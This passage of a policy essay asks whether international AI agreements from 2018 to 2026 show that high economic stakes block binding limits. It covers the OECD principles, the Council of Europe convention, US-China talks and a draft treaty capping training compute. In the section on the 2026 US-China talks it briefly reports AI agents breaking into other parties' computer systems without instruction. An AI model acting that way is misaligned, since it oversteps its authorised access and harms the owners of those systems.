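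El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supported some form of slowdown after several incidents in which AI systems behaved unpredictably. It adds that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to follow.

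## Does the record of agreements on AI fit the argument?

If premises 1 to 4 are right, governments should have found it easier to make binding commitments on AI before about 2022, when its value was harder to see, than after ChatGPT appeared that November. The commitments they have made since then should also be weakest where AI is worth most to them.

### The quiet years, 2018 to 2021

In December 2018 Canada and France announced plans for an international panel on AI. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments and has no power to bind them. The United States was the only G7 country that would not support the panel. American officials thought it would be bureaucratic and would encourage rules that slowed innovation. They agreed to support it in May 2020, by which time they saw it as a way for democracies to counter China's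 approach to AI. The panel began work that June as the Global Partnership on AI.

The United States did support the principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in May 2019. Forty-two governments agreed that AI should, among other things, be transparent, secure and respectful of human rights. The G20, which includes China, endorsed similar principles a month later. None of these texts is legally binding.

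The first treaty on AI came in 2024, after the years when agreement should have been easiest, so the first prediction is wrong if taken literally.

A defender of premise 3 can reply that governments also give an issue little attention when its stakes are low. In 2019 no government was proposing to limit the training of powerful models, because hardly any officials thought limits were needed. On this view, the absence of a treaty that nobody sought is not evidence against the premise. This defence seems fair for advanced AI, but it weakens the premise, because low stakes would then help only when governments already have a problem they want to solve, as the Moon Agreement also suggested.

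The defence does not work for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Governments had been discussing them in Geneva since 2014, under the convention they had used to ban blinding lasers in 1995. Few armies relied on such weapons and nobody knew how useful they would be, conditions that Scharre thought could make a weapon easier to ban. About 30 countries wanted a ban. The talks produced eleven non-binding principles in 2019, and a review conference in December 2021 ended without agreement to negotiate a treaty. Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed, and any one of them could have blocked an agreement because the forum works by consensus.

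The stakes may only look low in hindsight. In July 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. If so, AI in 2019 resembled the seabed in 1970, with little income but very large expectations. That would explain why agreement was not easy in the early years. It would also mean that governments never had the favourable period in which agreement was predicted, so the first prediction would be untested rather than false.

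### Where the commitments stop

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the European Union, began preparing a treaty on AI in 2019. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part in the negotiations. The resulting Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Its parties must ensure that their public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

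The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It mostly exempts research and development until a system is available for use. Each party may apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or deal with them by other measures. A government can therefore leave out its armed services and intelligence agencies, and place lighter requirements on the companies that build the leading models.

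This fits the second prediction well, but the exemption for national defence is no evidence of how governments value AI, because the Council's founding statute of 1949 excludes defence matters from everything it does. The exemption for national security and the choice over companies are better evidence, because the negotiators decided on them for this treaty. The United States was among the countries that pressed for leeway over companies.

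The UN General Assembly went about as far. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military uses. The panel summarises evidence and cannot prescribe policy. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In September Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that Washington would also press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI.

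A rise in the stakes does not easily explain the American vote, because the United States also resisted an advisory panel in 2019, when AI companies earned far less. Neither panel could have taken anything from an American company. More likely, officials in both years feared what a panel might lead to, much as the Americans and Soviets had argued in 1966 about inspecting Moon bases that did not exist.

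In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The relevant stakes are what each side gave up, which was very little. The United States had already adopted a policy of human control in 2022, and Beijing had given no sign of wanting a machine to make the decision. The statement appears to fit the prediction only if the stakes are judged by the danger of the subject, since few subjects are more dangerous and the commitment has no inspection or legal force. Governments can speak clearly about a dangerous subject when they give up nothing they want, as they did about bombs in orbit.

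### American and Chinese talks in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that their governments held a first dialogue on AI in September, while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public. After the two presidents met in Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

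On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. One incident that might qualify was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country without being told to.

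Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific military limits. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that nobody has explained what counts as human involvement. A commander might have to confirm every strike, or might only have to approve the operation as a whole. The second reading would leave most autonomous weapons unrestricted. In September the American defence secretary had announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

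Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had told a reporter that he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (quoted in Frudd's *Bessent*, 2026). The Antarctic papers did not show officials giving uncertain shares as a reason to sign, but here a president gives large stakes as a reason not to accept strict limits. This is about as direct as public evidence for premise 4 could be. Bessent made the same distinction when he said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States had to stay ahead.

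The order of events fits the argument less well. AI companies' income grew quickly during 2026, and organised interests grew with it, yet the two governments went from signing nothing in May to a dialogue and an incident channel in September, and an oral understanding in November. If rising stakes were the main influence, the talks should have become less productive. Fear is the more likely cause, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and KJZZ connects Trump's change of mind with a series of computer outages that led him to replace the White House's cyber director. These steps are small and Trump may reverse them, but premise 3 suggests movement in the opposite direction.

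VOA reports another explanation for the modest results from Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement harder. McGuire therefore sees uncertainty about who will win as an obstacle to a deal, whereas in Forethought's model it makes a deal attractive. He could be right if each government cares more about finishing first than about avoiding last place, because it would then not want to insure itself against losing.

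The six AI companies that signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September have a great deal of money at stake. Yet at a later meeting they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. These commitments are more specific than anything Washington and Beijing have published. Rivalry and the difficulty of checking on each other may therefore limit the talks between states at least as much as the money at stake does. But auditors and internal controls cost the companies little, and neither the accord nor the talks limits how powerful a model anyone may build.

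### Proposals that do not rely on uncertainty

Some people want governments to accept that kind of limit now, when the stakes are already clear. Their proposals have to give governments a reason to sign other than doubt about who will win.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence to be extremely dangerous. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They argue that countries should sign because they share the danger. In their view, governments should not accept even a 10 percent chance of human extinction, and a country that stopped alone would only let the next country take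 the lead.

The draft relies on verification rather than trust. It would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a cluster at the 16-chip limit performs 1.6 × 10¹⁶. It would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. A cheat with one small hidden cluster could therefore do some training that needs approval, but would struggle to do any that the treaty bans outright.

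The draft is pre-emptive only with respect to superintelligence, because its ban would also stop a kind of training that is already under way at scale and that organised interests would defend. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and an open model from OpenAI about 5 × 10²⁴, so both exceed the limit. Companies could keep using models they already have.

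Scher and colleagues set their thresholds low because they accept that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, cooperation collapsed when the students did not know the threshold for disaster. Writing a number into a treaty does not remove that uncertainty, and a government could still think that one slightly larger training run would be harmless. But inspectors can check whether a government has exceeded a definite limit, so a government that does so can expect others to notice and respond, whereas the students had no such means of punishing one another.

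The draft also shares some benefits. Countries that join could receive security guarantees and access to computing facilities for permitted uses, while those that refuse might face sanctions. This resembles the ozone treaty's combination of a fund and trade measures. These incentives are meant more for other countries than for the two leaders, who would join because of the danger and because they can check on each other.

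In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined a group of arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none includes conditions for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. Yet governments may refuse to limit AI unless they know how the limit could be lifted, especially since their views of the risks could change quickly. Finke recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation would work out when development can safely resume. Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

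The four-month notice period comes from the worry that a country outside the treaty might obtain enough chips to catch up with the members. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so with that much notice, members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

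Such a quick exit would ruin an insurance deal, but it does less damage to a treaty against a common danger, because members want the limit for as long as they believe in the danger. If they stopped believing in it, the treaty would end. Finke assumes that no member could physically stop another's development, so the main penalty for breaking the agreement would be a loss of reputation.

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, also start from shared danger. They treat warnings from the leaders of AI companies as grounds for urgent international efforts to regulate AI. These warnings carry some weight because they come from people who profit from AI, though those leaders may also prefer rules that bind their rivals.

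Britain has begun to act on similar fears. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 to agree in November 2027. Its four principles are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The compact appeals to a shared danger and includes a mild form of verification, but sets no limit on training. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarising a report by Politico, describes the British government as caught between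 an American administration that resists international regulation and increasingly grim warnings from the AI companies. Britain has less to lose than the two leaders in AI, whose approval it needs.

### The case against treaties that limit AI

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. But they argue that racing is worse. Whether a government agrees depends on how likely it thinks disaster is, how long the halt would last and how much it expects from AI.

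Suppose a country values everything it has now at 100 units. Without a treaty, advanced AI arrives at once, with a 10 percent chance of destroying both what the country already has and the benefits AI would bring. A treaty would remove the danger but delay the benefits, which the country discounts at 3 percent a year. The table gives the country's expected value in each case.

| What advanced AI would add | No treaty | Five-year delay | Twenty-year delay |
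|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 108 | 117 | 111 |
| 50 units | 135 | 143 | 128 |
| 200 units | 270 | 273 | 211 |

The five-year delay is better than no treaty in every row, though only slightly in the last. The twenty-year delay is better only when AI adds 20 units. A government can therefore take the danger seriously and still refuse a long halt because it expects large gains from AI. Large stakes remain an obstacle even when the reason to sign is shared danger rather than uncertainty. A risk-averse government would accept a longer delay than these figures imply. A government that put the chance of disaster at 1 percent would reject even the five-year delay in all three rows.

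Security officials have a different objection. Frudd reports Bessent's view that the best defence against attacks by Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. A treaty requiring both countries to stop AI development would also keep Chinese models from improving, but only if China complied. If inspectors missed a secret project, the country that had obeyed would be left without defences. Countries outside the treaty pose the same risk. Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition disrupt dangerous projects there if necessary, but using force against a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that many supporters of a treaty want to prevent.

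Limits on computing power also become weaker over time, because researchers find ways to get more from the same number of operations. If the amount needed for a given result halved every year, then after five years a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research, which is much harder to police than chips that inspectors can count in a building. Their draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers, which may work better in some countries than in others.

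Finke also identifies a problem with ending the limits. AI companies would work hard to meet whatever condition would lift the limits, whether or not the danger had passed, and other groups might try to keep the limits after they had served their purpose. If the treaty expired on a fixed date, companies that expected no renewal could spend the last years preparing to build as fast as possible. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments could disagree with its verdict and may be reluctant to let it decide at all.
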